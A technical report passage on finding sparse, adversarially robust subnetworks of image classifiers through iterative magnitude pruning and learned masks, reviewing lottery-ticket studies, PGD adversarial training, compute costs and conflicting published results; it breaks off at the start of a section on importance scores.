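# Iterative magnitude pruning and learned masks as ways to find adversarially robust subnetworks

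## Subnetworks, lottery tickets and adversarial robustness

Neural network pruning makes a network smaller by removing some of its weights, the adjustable numbers set by training, usually after training is finished. Engineers can often delete 90% of the weights and recover the original accuracy with a little more training. The remaining weights form a subnetwork, and the hard part is choosing which weights to keep. The best-known method, iterative magnitude pruning, repeatedly trains the network, deletes the smallest weights, and resets the rest to the values they had early in training. The main alternative is to learn which weights to keep by gradient descent on a measure of the subnetwork's performance.

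Researchers developed iterative magnitude pruning and learned masks with ordinary accuracy in mind. Some classifiers must also withstand inputs altered to fool them, and a network usually acquires that resistance only through special training that takes a lot of computation. Pruning can reduce this resistance while barely changing ordinary accuracy.

### Masks and the search problem

Let $\theta$ be the list of a network's $N$ weights. A mask $m$ is a list of $N$ zeros and ones, one per weight. The entrywise product $\theta \odot m$ keeps each weight where the mask is one and sets the others to zero. The subnetwork is the network with weights $\theta \odot m$. Its sparsity is the fraction of weights removed, which is $1 - k/N$ for a mask with $k$ ones, so 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten.

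The same total sparsity can be divided among the layers in different ways, and this division, the layer-wise sparsity, can matter a great deal. In VGG-19, a standard image classifier, the first layer has 1,728 weights and the last convolutional layer has 2.35 million (Frankle and Carbin, 2018, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*). If every layer were pruned to 98.5% sparsity, the first would keep about 26 weights, and everything the network can learn about an image would have to pass through them. Frankle and Carbin therefore ranked the weights of all the convolutional layers together and found smaller subnetworks that still worked.

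The search for a mask is a minimisation. In the form that Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) give in *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey of 26 methods, it reads (up to a constant factor)

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^N,\; \|m\|_0 \le k} \;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i,\, y_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ its correct label, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The expression $\|m\|_0$ is the number of ones in the mask. The weights stay fixed, and the goal is to find the mask with at most $k$ ones whose subnetwork has the lowest average loss.

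Trying every mask is infeasible. A layer of 100 weights has about 17 trillion masks that keep exactly ten of them, and testing a billion masks per second would take almost five hours. The smallest network in Frankle and Carbin's experiments, a classifier of handwritten digits called LeNet, has about 266,000 weights, and the number of masks that keep a tenth of them has more than 37,000 digits. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't apply either, because it makes small adjustments and each mask entry must be either zero or one.

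Theoretical results make an efficient exact method for finding the best mask seem unlikely. *Lookahead* (2020) proves that choosing a fixed number of entries to minimise even a quadratic function, a much simpler task, is NP-hard, so a fast exact method for it would show that P equals NP. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a large enough network with random weights contains, with high probability, a subnetwork that closely approximates any given smaller network without any training. Among very many random connections, a few will have weights close to each target weight, and the mask can keep those and drop the rest. For a two-layer target, three random layers are enough. An algorithm that always found the best mask would therefore also find nearly the best two-layer network for any data, which no efficient algorithm can do under certain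 hardness assumptions.

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee for every possible dataset, but some methods may still do well on photographs or text. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) lists efficient pruning algorithms that provably work under mild assumptions on the data as an open direction. In practice, every method is a shortcut. Magnitude pruning replaces the minimisation with the rule of thumb that small weights matter least, and learned masks replace the zeros and ones with continuous values that gradient descent can adjust.

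### Winning tickets and compressed networks

If a small subnetwork can do the job, why not train it from the start and save the cost of the large one? Before 2018 the usual experience was that this failed: the architectures left over from pruning reached lower accuracy when researchers gave them fresh random weights and trained them again. Frankle and Carbin's answer was that the starting values matter. Their lottery ticket hypothesis is the claim that a dense network with random initial weights contains a subnetwork which, trained alone from those same initial weights, matches the test accuracy of the full network in no more training steps. In symbols, let the full network reach its lowest validation loss at step $j$ with test accuracy $a$. The hypothesis is then that some mask $m$ exists for which the subnetwork, starting from $\theta_0 \odot m$, reaches its own lowest validation loss at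 step $j'$ with accuracy $a'$, where

$$j' \le j, \qquad a' \ge a, \qquad \|m\|_0 \ll N.$$

Such a subnetwork is called a winning ticket because random initialisation can be pictured as a lottery in which a few combinations of connections and starting values happen to be good.

The evidence came from a control experiment as much as from the tickets themselves. On LeNet, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network, and accuracy fell below the full network's only when about 2.9% of the weights remained. Frankle and Carbin then kept each mask and drew new random starting values. Accuracy now fell below the original with 21.1% of the weights still in place. So at high sparsity the mask alone doesn't account for the ticket's success, and a ticket is properly a pair, a mask together with the weights from which training starts. (Readers who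 go to the paper should know that it uses "sparsity" for the share of weights kept, the reverse of the usage here.)

The original claim held up less well on larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) pruned ResNet-50, a 25-million-weight classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. Retrained from its initial weights, the subnetwork classified 73.7% of test images correctly, 2.4 points below the full network and barely above the 73.1% of a randomly chosen subnetwork. When they instead reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training, they found subnetworks that matched the full network. Most later work has accepted this looser definition, and this report uses it from here on. A winning ticket is therefore a subnetwork that can be trained alone, from its original or early weights, to the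 full network's accuracy.

Under the lottery ticket hypothesis, winning tickets exist, but finding them has taken a lot of computation. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (Maene, Li and Moens, 2021) argued from experiments that iterative magnitude pruning could not have found the existing tickets without first training the dense network.

Engineers in industry usually compress a network by training it, pruning it, and then continuing to train the surviving weights from their final values rather than returning to early ones. This is called fine-tuning. *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) defines how it differs from rewinding. Let $W_t$ be the weights after $t$ of $T$ training epochs (passes through the data), and let $m$ be the pruning mask. Fine-tuning for $t$ epochs starts from $W_T \odot m$ and keeps the small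 learning rate at which training ended. Rewinding starts from $W_{T-t} \odot m$ and repeats the last $t$ epochs of the original schedule, including its learning rates. The final networks will differ even if the mask is the same.

Rewinding also gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning in every network that Renda and colleagues tried. They also tested a hybrid that keeps the final weights and replays only the learning rates, and it matched or beat full rewinding in every case. This suggests that much of the accuracy gain from rewinding comes from the larger learning rate, not the old weights. A comparison between a ticket found by one method and a compressed network found by another is therefore weak evidence of which method chose the better mask, since the retraining differs as well.

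### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives a well-known demonstration, in which a change too small to see altered the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. The method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then, in a single step, moves every pixel value by the same tiny amount in whichever direction increases the loss. In one of the paper's tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

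The definition includes a limit because an attacker without one could swap the picture for another. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The usual limit for small images is 8/255, which lets the attacker move every colour value up or down by at most eight levels. If $\delta$ is the change and pixel values are rescaled to between 0 and 1, the condition is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where the norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. For ImageNet the usual limit is 4/255.

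Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the one-step attack to find stronger adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made it the standard tool in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

1. Start from the image plus a random change within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
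4. Pull back any value that has gone past the limit, or outside the range of valid colours, and return to step 2.

Each step of the attack computes $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$, where $\Pi$ pulls the result back within the limit. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two pixel levels each, with a limit of eight levels. Four steps can move a pixel from its original value to the limit, so the attack has three steps left to change direction.

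A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it gets right, and its robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker may alter each image within the limit. Accuracy under any particular attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where that one failed. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Researchers now mostly report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

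Results have improved considerably since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% across 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit. The most robust model reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. Because robustness still tends to lower clean accuracy, a comparison of pruned networks needs both figures for each network.

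### Training against the attacker

These models owe their resistance mostly to adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated against the current model. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over changes:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause by changing an image, given the current weights. The outer minimum is over the weights, which the trainer chooses to keep that worst-case loss low. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in Mądry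 and colleagues' experiments.

Mądry and colleagues found that a classifier needs a bigger network to be robust than to be accurate on clean images. A robust classifier has to assign the same class to a whole box of possible images around each training image, so the boundary between classes has to wind between boxes instead of between points. When they trained very small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. Pruning removes capacity, so one might expect it to reduce robust accuracy before clean accuracy. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they varied the width of dense networks, and a sparse subnetwork of a wide network differs from a narrow dense one.

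### The robust version of the search

Putting the adversarial loss into the mask problem takes one change. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) did this in *HYDRA*, and Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, state the problem in the same way:

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^N,\; \|m\|_0 \le k} \;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i).$$

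The attack targets the masked network, so each candidate mask needs its own adversarial examples. The number of possible masks is the same as without an attacker, but evaluating a mask takes more computation because each evaluation includes an attack. A subnetwork that solves this problem is a robust ticket if it can also be trained alone from its original or early weights and match the full network in clean and robust accuracy.

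The loss that trains the weights and the loss that picks the mask can be different. One can train a network on clean images and then search it for a robust subnetwork, and Sehwag and colleagues found highly robust subnetworks inside networks that were not robust. Information about the attacker can therefore enter through the weights, the mask, or both.

Magnitude pruning picks a mask using only the size of each weight, without evaluating the standard or adversarial loss. Sehwag and colleagues object that this rule stays the same whatever the training objective was. The objection isn't decisive, because adversarial training shapes the sizes of the weights, and a weight may be large because it helps resist the attack. Whether weight size reflects robustness well enough to choose a good mask is an empirical question.

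Published findings on how pruning affects adversarial robustness conflict. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) contrasts earlier work in which magnitude pruning kept clean accuracy but heavy pruning cut robustness substantially with other work in which pruning improved robustness, even without adversarial training. Some of the favourable results deserve suspicion, since Sehwag and colleagues noted that in certain earlier cases the apparent gains in robustness shrank once the attacker adapted to the defence. Many of the studies also differ in several ways at once, such as the rule that ranks the weights, the loss behind the ranking (clean or adversarial), the layer-wise sparsity, and whether pruning happens in one step or over many rounds, but credit the outcome to just one of these. With the loss, sparsity and schedule held fixed, does a mask chosen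 by weight size, without direct use of the attack, preserve robust accuracy as well as it preserves clean accuracy?

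## Finding a subnetwork by iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin found the first winning tickets with iterative magnitude pruning (IMP), and most later searches for tickets use the same method or a shortened form of it. Each round consists of training the network as usual, removing the weights with the smallest magnitudes, and resetting the remaining weights to their initial values.

1. Give the dense network random weights $\theta_0$. Train it for a small number of steps $k$ and save the weights $\theta_k$. (In the original method $k$ is zero, so the saved weights are the random ones.)
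2. Train the network to the end.
3. Sort the weights still in the network by absolute value, and set the mask to zero for the smallest fifth.
4. Rewind every surviving weight to its value in $\theta_k$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network reaches the desired sparsity.
6. Train the final subnetwork from $\theta_k \odot m$ and measure its accuracy.

Write $W^{(i)}$ for the weights at the end of training in round $i$, and $\tau_i$ for the size that separates the smallest fifth of the surviving weights from the rest. The mask entry for weight $j$ then changes by the rule

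$$m^{(i)}_j = m^{(i-1)}_j \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\,|W^{(i)}_j| > \tau_i\,\big],$$

where the bracketed term equals one if the condition holds and zero if not. Each new mask is a product with the old one, so a weight that leaves the network never comes back. The trained values have no further use once the sort is done. Step 4 overwrites them, and all that survives of the training run is the mask.

Step 6 is needed because we can't tell whether a mask works until we train the subnetwork. In a search with many rounds, each round's training run also tests the previous round's mask, so 21 rounds yield 21 candidate subnetworks of increasing sparsity. Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2026), in *One Loop, Two Gains*, define the winning ticket as the sparsest candidate whose accuracy stays within a chosen margin of the dense network's.

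One-shot magnitude pruning needs a single training run before the cut, but it ranks every weight by its size in the dense network. Those sizes change as the network shrinks, because the remaining weights compensate for the removed ones and some of them grow. Tscheschner and colleagues give this drift as the reason to rank the weights again after each small cut, and they note that iterative pruning generally outperforms a single cut at high sparsity.

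### The schedule and its cost

Each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, so the sparsity after $i$ rounds is $1 - 0.8^i$. The table assumes 100 epochs per training run, includes the final run of step 6, and does not subtract the few steps that rewinding saves.

| Rounds | Weights kept | Sparsity | Epochs in total | Cost with 10-step PGD, in clean epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 200 | 2,200 |
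| 5 | 32.8% | 67.2% | 600 | 6,600 |
| 10 | 10.7% | 89.3% | 1,100 | 12,100 |
| 14 | 4.4% | 95.6% | 1,500 | 16,500 |
| 21 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 2,200 | 24,200 |

The last column follows from counting passes through the network. A clean training step takes one forward and one backward pass. With 10-step PGD, an adversarial training step takes ten of these pairs to build the altered images and an eleventh to update the weights, so each epoch takes about eleven times as much compute. Adversarially training one dense network for 100 epochs therefore takes about as much compute as 1,100 clean epochs, and a search down to 99.1% sparsity takes 22 times that.

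Graphics processors generally don't skip zeros scattered at random through a layer, so the 22 runs take much closer to the compute of 22 dense runs than to the roughly five that sparsity could in principle allow. The lower figure assumes that the hardware skips every zero and that compute is proportional to the number of remaining weights, which gives $1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots + 0.8^{21} \approx 4.96$ dense runs.

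Tscheschner and colleagues write that the need for repeated training has largely kept IMP a tool for analysis rather than deployment. They avoid adding training runs by pruning during active learning, where a scoring rule picks the examples to label next and engineers already retrain the model from scratch after each new batch of labels. Adding a pruning step to each of those runs produced subnetworks that matched the dense network's clean accuracy at sparsities up to 95%. Their version also restores some removed weights at random before each round, because a weight that was useless on a small labelled set may matter on a larger one.

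### Where to rewind

Rewinding to the random starting weights is the most direct test of the lottery ticket hypothesis, and it works on small networks. Frankle and Carbin trained LeNet for 50,000 steps, long enough for nearly every network to fit its training images perfectly. IMP still improved test accuracy by up to 0.35 percentage points, so the tickets' advantage was not just faster learning.

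Larger networks such as ResNet-50 need rewinding to an early training step instead, and Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues offered an explanation. They trained two copies of a network from identical weights, showed them the training images in different orders, and checked whether the error stayed low along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. IMP subnetworks matched the dense network only when they passed this check. Small networks passed even when the image orders differed from the start, but large ones passed only if the copies first trained identically for a short time. Before that point, the order of the images had too much influence on where training ended up.

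Rewinding to an early step requires saving only one extra copy of the weights. It weakens the claim slightly, because the ticket is no longer present at initialisation. Frankle's later thesis reports that subnetworks found this way are as small as those from the best methods that prune after training.

### Ranking within layers or across the network

Step 3 does not specify whether to rank weights within each layer or across the whole network. Removing the smallest fifth of the weights in every layer gives all layers the same sparsity. Ranking the whole network's weights together makes each layer's sparsity depend on how large its weights are relative to those in other layers.

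Removing the same fraction of weights from every layer can leave small layers with too few. The version of LeNet in *robust-sparse-networks* (Cosentino, Zaiter and colleagues, 2019), the code release for an early study of robust tickets, has three layers with 235,200, 30,000 and 1,000 weights. After 20 rounds of removing a fifth of the remaining weights, the last layer would keep about 12 weights to separate ten digits, or about one per digit. Cosentino and colleagues therefore removed only a tenth of that layer's remaining weights in each round, which leaves about 122. The whole network then keeps about 3,200 of its 266,200 weights, a sparsity of 98.8%.

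Ranking all weights in a single list avoids setting such rates by hand. But layers differ in the typical size of their weights, so a layer with small weights can lose nearly all of them, and at very high sparsity pruning can disconnect the network.

The choice between layer-by-layer and network-wide ranking also affects robustness. In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained several image classifiers, pruned them in one shot by weight size, and adversarially retrained what was left. They compared the two rankings at 90% sparsity on five combinations of network and dataset. Network-wide ranking gave higher clean accuracy in all five and higher accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack in four. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the layer-by-layer mask reached 72.1% clean and 41.98% robust accuracy, against 79.83% and 44.36% for the network-wide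 mask. For ResNet18, the gap in robust accuracy was much smaller, with 46.76% for the layer-by-layer mask and 47.09% for the network-wide mask. Each pair used the same ranking criterion, loss and number of rounds, so the comparison isolates the effect of layer-wise sparsity.

### Clean or adversarial training inside the loop

Steps 2 and 6 both require a loss. A researcher who wants a robust subnetwork can use adversarial training throughout, or search with clean training and use adversarial training only on the final subnetwork. With 21 rounds of 100 epochs, the second option takes about as much compute as 3,200 clean epochs, compared with 24,200 for adversarial training throughout.

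Step 3 ranks weights by size alone, so the loss can affect the mask only through the sizes the weights reach during training. The extra 21,000 epochs would therefore change the mask only if they changed that ranking. If clean and adversarial training ranked the weights in the same order, the masks would be identical, even if the networks behaved very differently under attack.

There is some reason to think that the sizes do carry information about the loss. Image classifiers usually train with weight decay, which pulls every weight a little toward zero at each step. If training came to a complete rest, this pull would exactly balance the pull of the loss on each weight:

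$$\lambda\,|W_j| = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_j}\right|,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. A weight would then stay large only where the loss kept pushing it away from zero, and with adversarial training $L$ is the loss under attack. Real training stops well short of this balance, so the equation is a motivation for ranking by size and not a guarantee.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, plotted the weights of VGG-16 at three widths and found fewer weights near zero after adversarial training than after clean training. They took this as a sign that robust networks are harder to prune. When they pruned adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks without retraining, almost all of them dropped to 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance level for ten classes. The retraining in each round of IMP is therefore essential.

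### The dispute over robust tickets

In 2019 two groups adversarially trained small networks on the same handwritten digits, the MNIST collection, and drew opposite conclusions about winning tickets.

Cosentino and colleagues followed the original procedure closely. They ran 20 rounds of 50,000 training steps on LeNet, using both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and averaged the results over five trials. Half of the training loss came from clean images and half from adversarial images made with either a single gradient step or ten steps of PGD. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared resetting the weights to their original values, drawing new random values, and continuing from the trained values. They concluded that tickets exist in this setting because IMP with adversarial training found networks that were both sparse and robust.

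This is an easy test, though. Most pixels in MNIST are close to black or white, and a change of 0.3 can't move those pixels past the midpoint, so a network can undo much of the attack by rounding. The experiments also used the same kind of attack for training and evaluation, so for the networks trained on single-step attacks, a good score shows little more than resistance to a weak attack.

Ye and colleagues found that a narrow network often failed to train adversarially from starting weights inherited from a wider one. They used a LeNet in five widths, from 1 to 16, where width 1 has two filters in its first layer and four in its second. For ten pairs of widths, they gave the narrower network the corresponding part of the wider network's starting weights and trained it adversarially. Only four of the ten trained properly. The other six ended at 11.35% accuracy with and without an attack,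 which is the proportion of ones in the MNIST test set, so they gave the same answer to every image. Ye and colleagues' own method adversarially trains the wide network while gradually pulling its weights toward a sparse copy. Shrinking from width 4 to width 2 this way gave 97.68% clean and 91.77% robust accuracy, while the width 2 network that only inherited its starting weights from width 4 failed.

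All three pairs that ended at width 4 or more succeeded, and so did dense networks of those widths when Ye and colleagues trained them adversarially from scratch. Only one of the seven pairs that ended at width 1 or 2 succeeded, and dense networks of those widths also failed when trained this way. At width 1, Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of drawing the starting weights with each of three optimisers. Only two of the 21 combinations exceeded 11.35% accuracy, and the better one averaged 78.86% clean and 70.47% robust accuracy. So the outcome mostly depended on whether adversarial training could get a dense network of that width to start learning.

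Wang and colleagues, who did find tickets, attributed Ye and colleagues' negative result to layer-wise pruning, in which small layers become bottlenecks before a ticket can emerge. This is a reasonable guess, since the framework in that part of the study removed whole filters, in the same proportion from every layer. But Ye and colleagues state explicitly that their experiment on tickets involved no pruning. They trained narrower dense networks with inherited starting weights, and did not rank individual weights by size, within layers or otherwise.

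Layer-wise ranking also seems to do too little harm to explain a collapse. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it lowered ResNet18's robust accuracy by a third of a point at 90% sparsity, and even VGG16 lost only a few points. The comparison isn't exact, because those networks kept their trained weights after pruning, which makes retraining easier. Still, a more likely explanation is that Ye and colleagues tested something other than IMP. Their result fits what Mądry and colleagues saw when they trained very small dense networks against PGD, and it has little bearing on sparse subnetworks of wide networks. A later review, Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, counts Ye and colleagues' study as evidence in favour of pruning, because the pruned networks were much more robust than compact networks of comparable size.

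The positive evidence on larger networks comes mainly from Wang and colleagues, whose work Liao, Wang and colleagues (2022) later published in a journal under the same title. They used adversarial training in every round, ranked the weights of the whole network together, and reset the remaining weights to their initial values. But they trained for only one epoch before each cut, and three cuts of 30% of the original weights brought the network to 90% sparsity. The whole procedure took 240 epochs. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity.

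| Network | Dense | One-shot, then retrained | Iterative, reset to initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 82.84 / 49.40 | 83.89 / 47.09 | 70.29 / 47.36 |
| VGG16 | 78.57 / 44.68 | 79.83 / 44.36 | 78.87 / 45.15 |

On ResNet18, Wang and colleagues report robust accuracy of 47.36% for the iterative subnetwork and 47.09% for the other, and they highlight this as a win for the iterative method. The gap is 27 images out of 10,000, and they don't report the spread across repeated runs. The iterative subnetwork's clean accuracy is 70.29%, which is 13.6 points lower than the other's. Their results for 95% sparsity also list 70.29%, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. Neither subnetwork reaches the dense network's robust accuracy of 49.40%, so neither is a robust ticket at this sparsity.

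The VGG16 result is better evidence. The iterative subnetwork matches or exceeds the dense network in both clean and robust accuracy. It also does so on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, where it reaches 45.76% clean and 18.89% robust accuracy, against 44.44% and 18.86% for the dense network. The subnetwork therefore meets the definition of a robust ticket, at least against PGD.

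Neither row shows that iterative pruning picks better masks than one-shot pruning, because the methods differ in more than the number of rounds. The one-shot networks trained fully before pruning and kept their trained weights afterwards, whereas the iterative networks trained for one epoch per round and were then reset to their initial weights.

Wang and colleagues found robust tickets at up to 80% sparsity with no noticeable loss for both ResNet18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Under clean training, they put the limit at about 88% for ResNet18 and 92% for VGG16. They suggest that the limits differ because robust classification needs extra capacity. By contrast, in *The lottery ticket hypothesis in an adversarial setting*, a master's thesis that Carbin supervised, Gilles (2020) found that adversarially trained image classifiers contained matching subnetworks up to 96% smaller than the original,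 and that the smallest ones were always about the same size as under clean training.

The two findings may not conflict. Gilles looked for subnetworks that emerge early in training, while Wang and colleagues reset the weights to their random initial values, which fails on large networks even under clean training. Their one-epoch rounds also leave little time for the weight sizes to become informative. If either shortcut lowered their pruning limit, the extra weights they attribute to robustness would partly reflect a weaker search. An experiment that varied only the loss, with full-length rounds and the same rewinding step, would settle this.

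Training details also matter. Wang and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Li and colleagues designed a learning-rate schedule for the search and explained why Ye and colleagues had found no tickets. Li and colleagues identified subnetworks that converge unusually fast, which cut total adversarial training time on CIFAR-10 by up to 49%. The effect held in what they called a restrictive setting, with a carefully chosen learning rate, pruning ratio and network size. Wang and colleagues tried pruning in a few large cuts, as Li and colleagues had done, but this did no better than their own iterative version.

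*Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets* (2022) proves that a network at initialisation contains a sparse subnetwork that adversarial training can make robust from scratch. The proof relies on the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks change during training. The proof does not guarantee that ranking weights by size would find this subnetwork.

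### Tickets found early in training

The full search takes 22 training runs, some of which may be unnecessary. Earlier work on clean accuracy had found that the mask from magnitude pruning settles within the first few epochs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used this in *Sparsity Winning Twice* to find subnetworks for adversarial training, which they named Robust Bird tickets.

Their procedure trains the dense network on clean images. After every epoch it computes the mask that one-shot magnitude pruning would produce at the target sparsity, without applying it, and stores the most recent few masks. The distance between two masks is based on the number of entries on which they disagree. When all the stored masks are within a set distance of each other (0.1 in the experiments), the search stops and the subnetwork is adversarially trained for 200 epochs. Because the procedure prunes only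 once, early in training, it is a form of one-shot pruning and not IMP, but it takes from IMP the idea that a subnetwork chosen by weight size can train well on its own.

Chen and colleagues compared these subnetworks with several alternatives using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, testing them with 20 steps of PGD. The table shows their results at 90% sparsity. Robust accuracy on test images usually peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, so the table gives it for both the best epoch, chosen on separate validation images, and the last epoch. Clean accuracy is for the best epoch. Training computation includes only operations on the remaining weights.

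| Subnetwork | Robust, best epoch | Robust, last epoch | Clean | Training computation, dense = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 51.10 | 43.61 | 81.15 | 1.00 |
| One-shot magnitude pruning | 49.31 | 46.11 | 77.99 | 1.14 |
| Robust Bird | 49.09 | 46.56 | 77.96 | 0.17 |
| Random mask | 47.09 | 44.97 | 75.25 | 0.10 |
| Random mask, layer-wise sparsity set by a formula | 49.74 | 48.05 | 81.06 | 0.18 |

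Whether the Robust Bird subnetwork counts as a robust ticket depends on which dense checkpoint it is compared with. At the last epoch, its robust accuracy is almost three points higher than the dense network's, although its clean accuracy is lower. But an engineer who wanted a robust dense network would stop training at the best epoch, and compared with that checkpoint, the subnetwork is two points worse on robust accuracy and three points worse on clean accuracy. Sparsity here reduces overfitting to the attack, which early stopping also does. The result was better on VGG-16 with CIFAR-100, where at 80% sparsity the subnetwork's best epoch slightly beat the dense network's on both clean and robust accuracy.

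Searching early seems to lose very little accuracy compared with training fully before pruning. Robust Bird and ordinary one-shot pruning are within half a point of each other in every accuracy column, and the early search needed about 85% less computation at this sparsity. Chen and colleagues overstate their result when they say their method has clear advantages on every measure, since one-shot pruning is slightly ahead at the best epoch.

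The last row of the table weakens the case for ranking weights by size. Its mask is random within each layer, and a formula that doesn't use trained weights sets the share of weights each layer keeps. This mask had higher robust and clean accuracy than both size-based masks, while a random mask without the formula did worse than either. Some of the benefit of magnitude pruning may therefore come from how it divides sparsity among the layers, rather than from which weights it keeps within them. The differences in robust accuracy among the better masks are small enough that they could shift in repeated runs, but the gap between the two random masks is too large for that.

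Chen and colleagues also tested whether the search should use adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, they compared tickets from clean training with tickets from single-step and 10-step adversarial training. At 90% and 95% sparsity, the tickets from clean training, which takes less computation, had up to 1.27 points higher robust accuracy after the final adversarial training. Chen and colleagues suggest that clean training establishes the important connections sooner. The comparison held the ranking rule, the number of cuts and the final training fixed, but it used masks from the first few epochs. Adversarial training may need longer to affect the weight magnitudes, so a search with full-length rounds could give a different result.

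Their most accurate networks came from letting removed weights return, which IMP and Robust Bird do not allow. Their method, Flying Bird, starts adversarial training from a random mask. At regular intervals, it removes the smallest weights and restores an equal number of previously removed weights, choosing those with the largest gradients. At 90% sparsity this reached 50.97% robust accuracy at the best epoch, close to the dense network's 51.10%, with 79.62% clean accuracy. Because gradients of the adversarial loss help decide which weights return, the attack affects the mask directly and not just through weight size.

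### Magnitude pruning within a single training run

Another way to save computation is to keep the gradual cuts and drop the retraining. Qureshi, Benhidour and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning*, prune a little after every epoch of one training run. The target sparsity rises in a straight line,

$$s_t = s_i + (s_f - s_i)\,\frac{t - t_{\text{start}}}{t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{start}}},$$

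from an initial sparsity $s_i$ at epoch $t_{\text{start}}$ to the final sparsity $s_f$ at epoch $t_{\text{end}}$. At each epoch the method ranks the surviving weights of all layers together and removes enough of the smallest to meet the target. With 200 epochs and a final sparsity of 80%, that is about 0.4% of the original weights per epoch. Removed weights stay out, as in IMP, but the survivors never rewind. They simply continue training. The result is a compressed network and not a winning ticket, since no one has trained the final subnetwork alone from early weights.

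The method preserves clean accuracy well. A dense ResNet-18 reached 95.27% on CIFAR-10, and the pruned versions reached 95.24% at 80% sparsity, 95.06% at 90% and 93.86% at 95%, averaged over five runs each. Qureshi and colleagues also compared their 95.12% at 72.9% sparsity with the 90.5% that Frankle and Carbin had published for IMP. This comparison is unfair because they didn't rerun IMP, and in their own control experiment even a random mask at the same sparsity reached 92.35%. Much of the difference must therefore come from the network and the training recipe. The random mask is the more useful baseline, and ranking weights by size improved on it by 2.77 points.

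With adversarial training in place of clean training, a single run of this kind would take little more compute than adversarially training the dense network once, while ten rounds of IMP would take about eleven times as much as that dense training. Qureshi and colleagues measured only clean accuracy, so we can't infer from their match within a tenth of a point whether the same network would stay accurate under PGD.

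## Finding a subnetwork by optimising the mask

Learning the mask lets an attack directly influence which weights are kept, whereas in magnitude pruning it can do so only by changing the weights' sizes. The search tests a candidate subnetwork, under attack if robustness is the goal, and then changes the mask to lower the loss. To do this, every such method attaches an adjustable number to each weight and derives the mask from those numbers. One technique, importance scores, keeps the weights with the largest numbers. The other, the hard concrete gate, turns each number into a random value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weight by it.

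### Importance scores

An importance score is a trainable number attached to a weight, and the weights with the highest scores stay in the network. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, write magnitude pruning and its learned rivals in one notation, which makes the difference between them easy to see. If $s_j$ is the score of weight $j$ and $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest score, the mask is

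$$m_j = \mathbb{1}\big[\,s_j \ge s_{(k)}\,\big].$$

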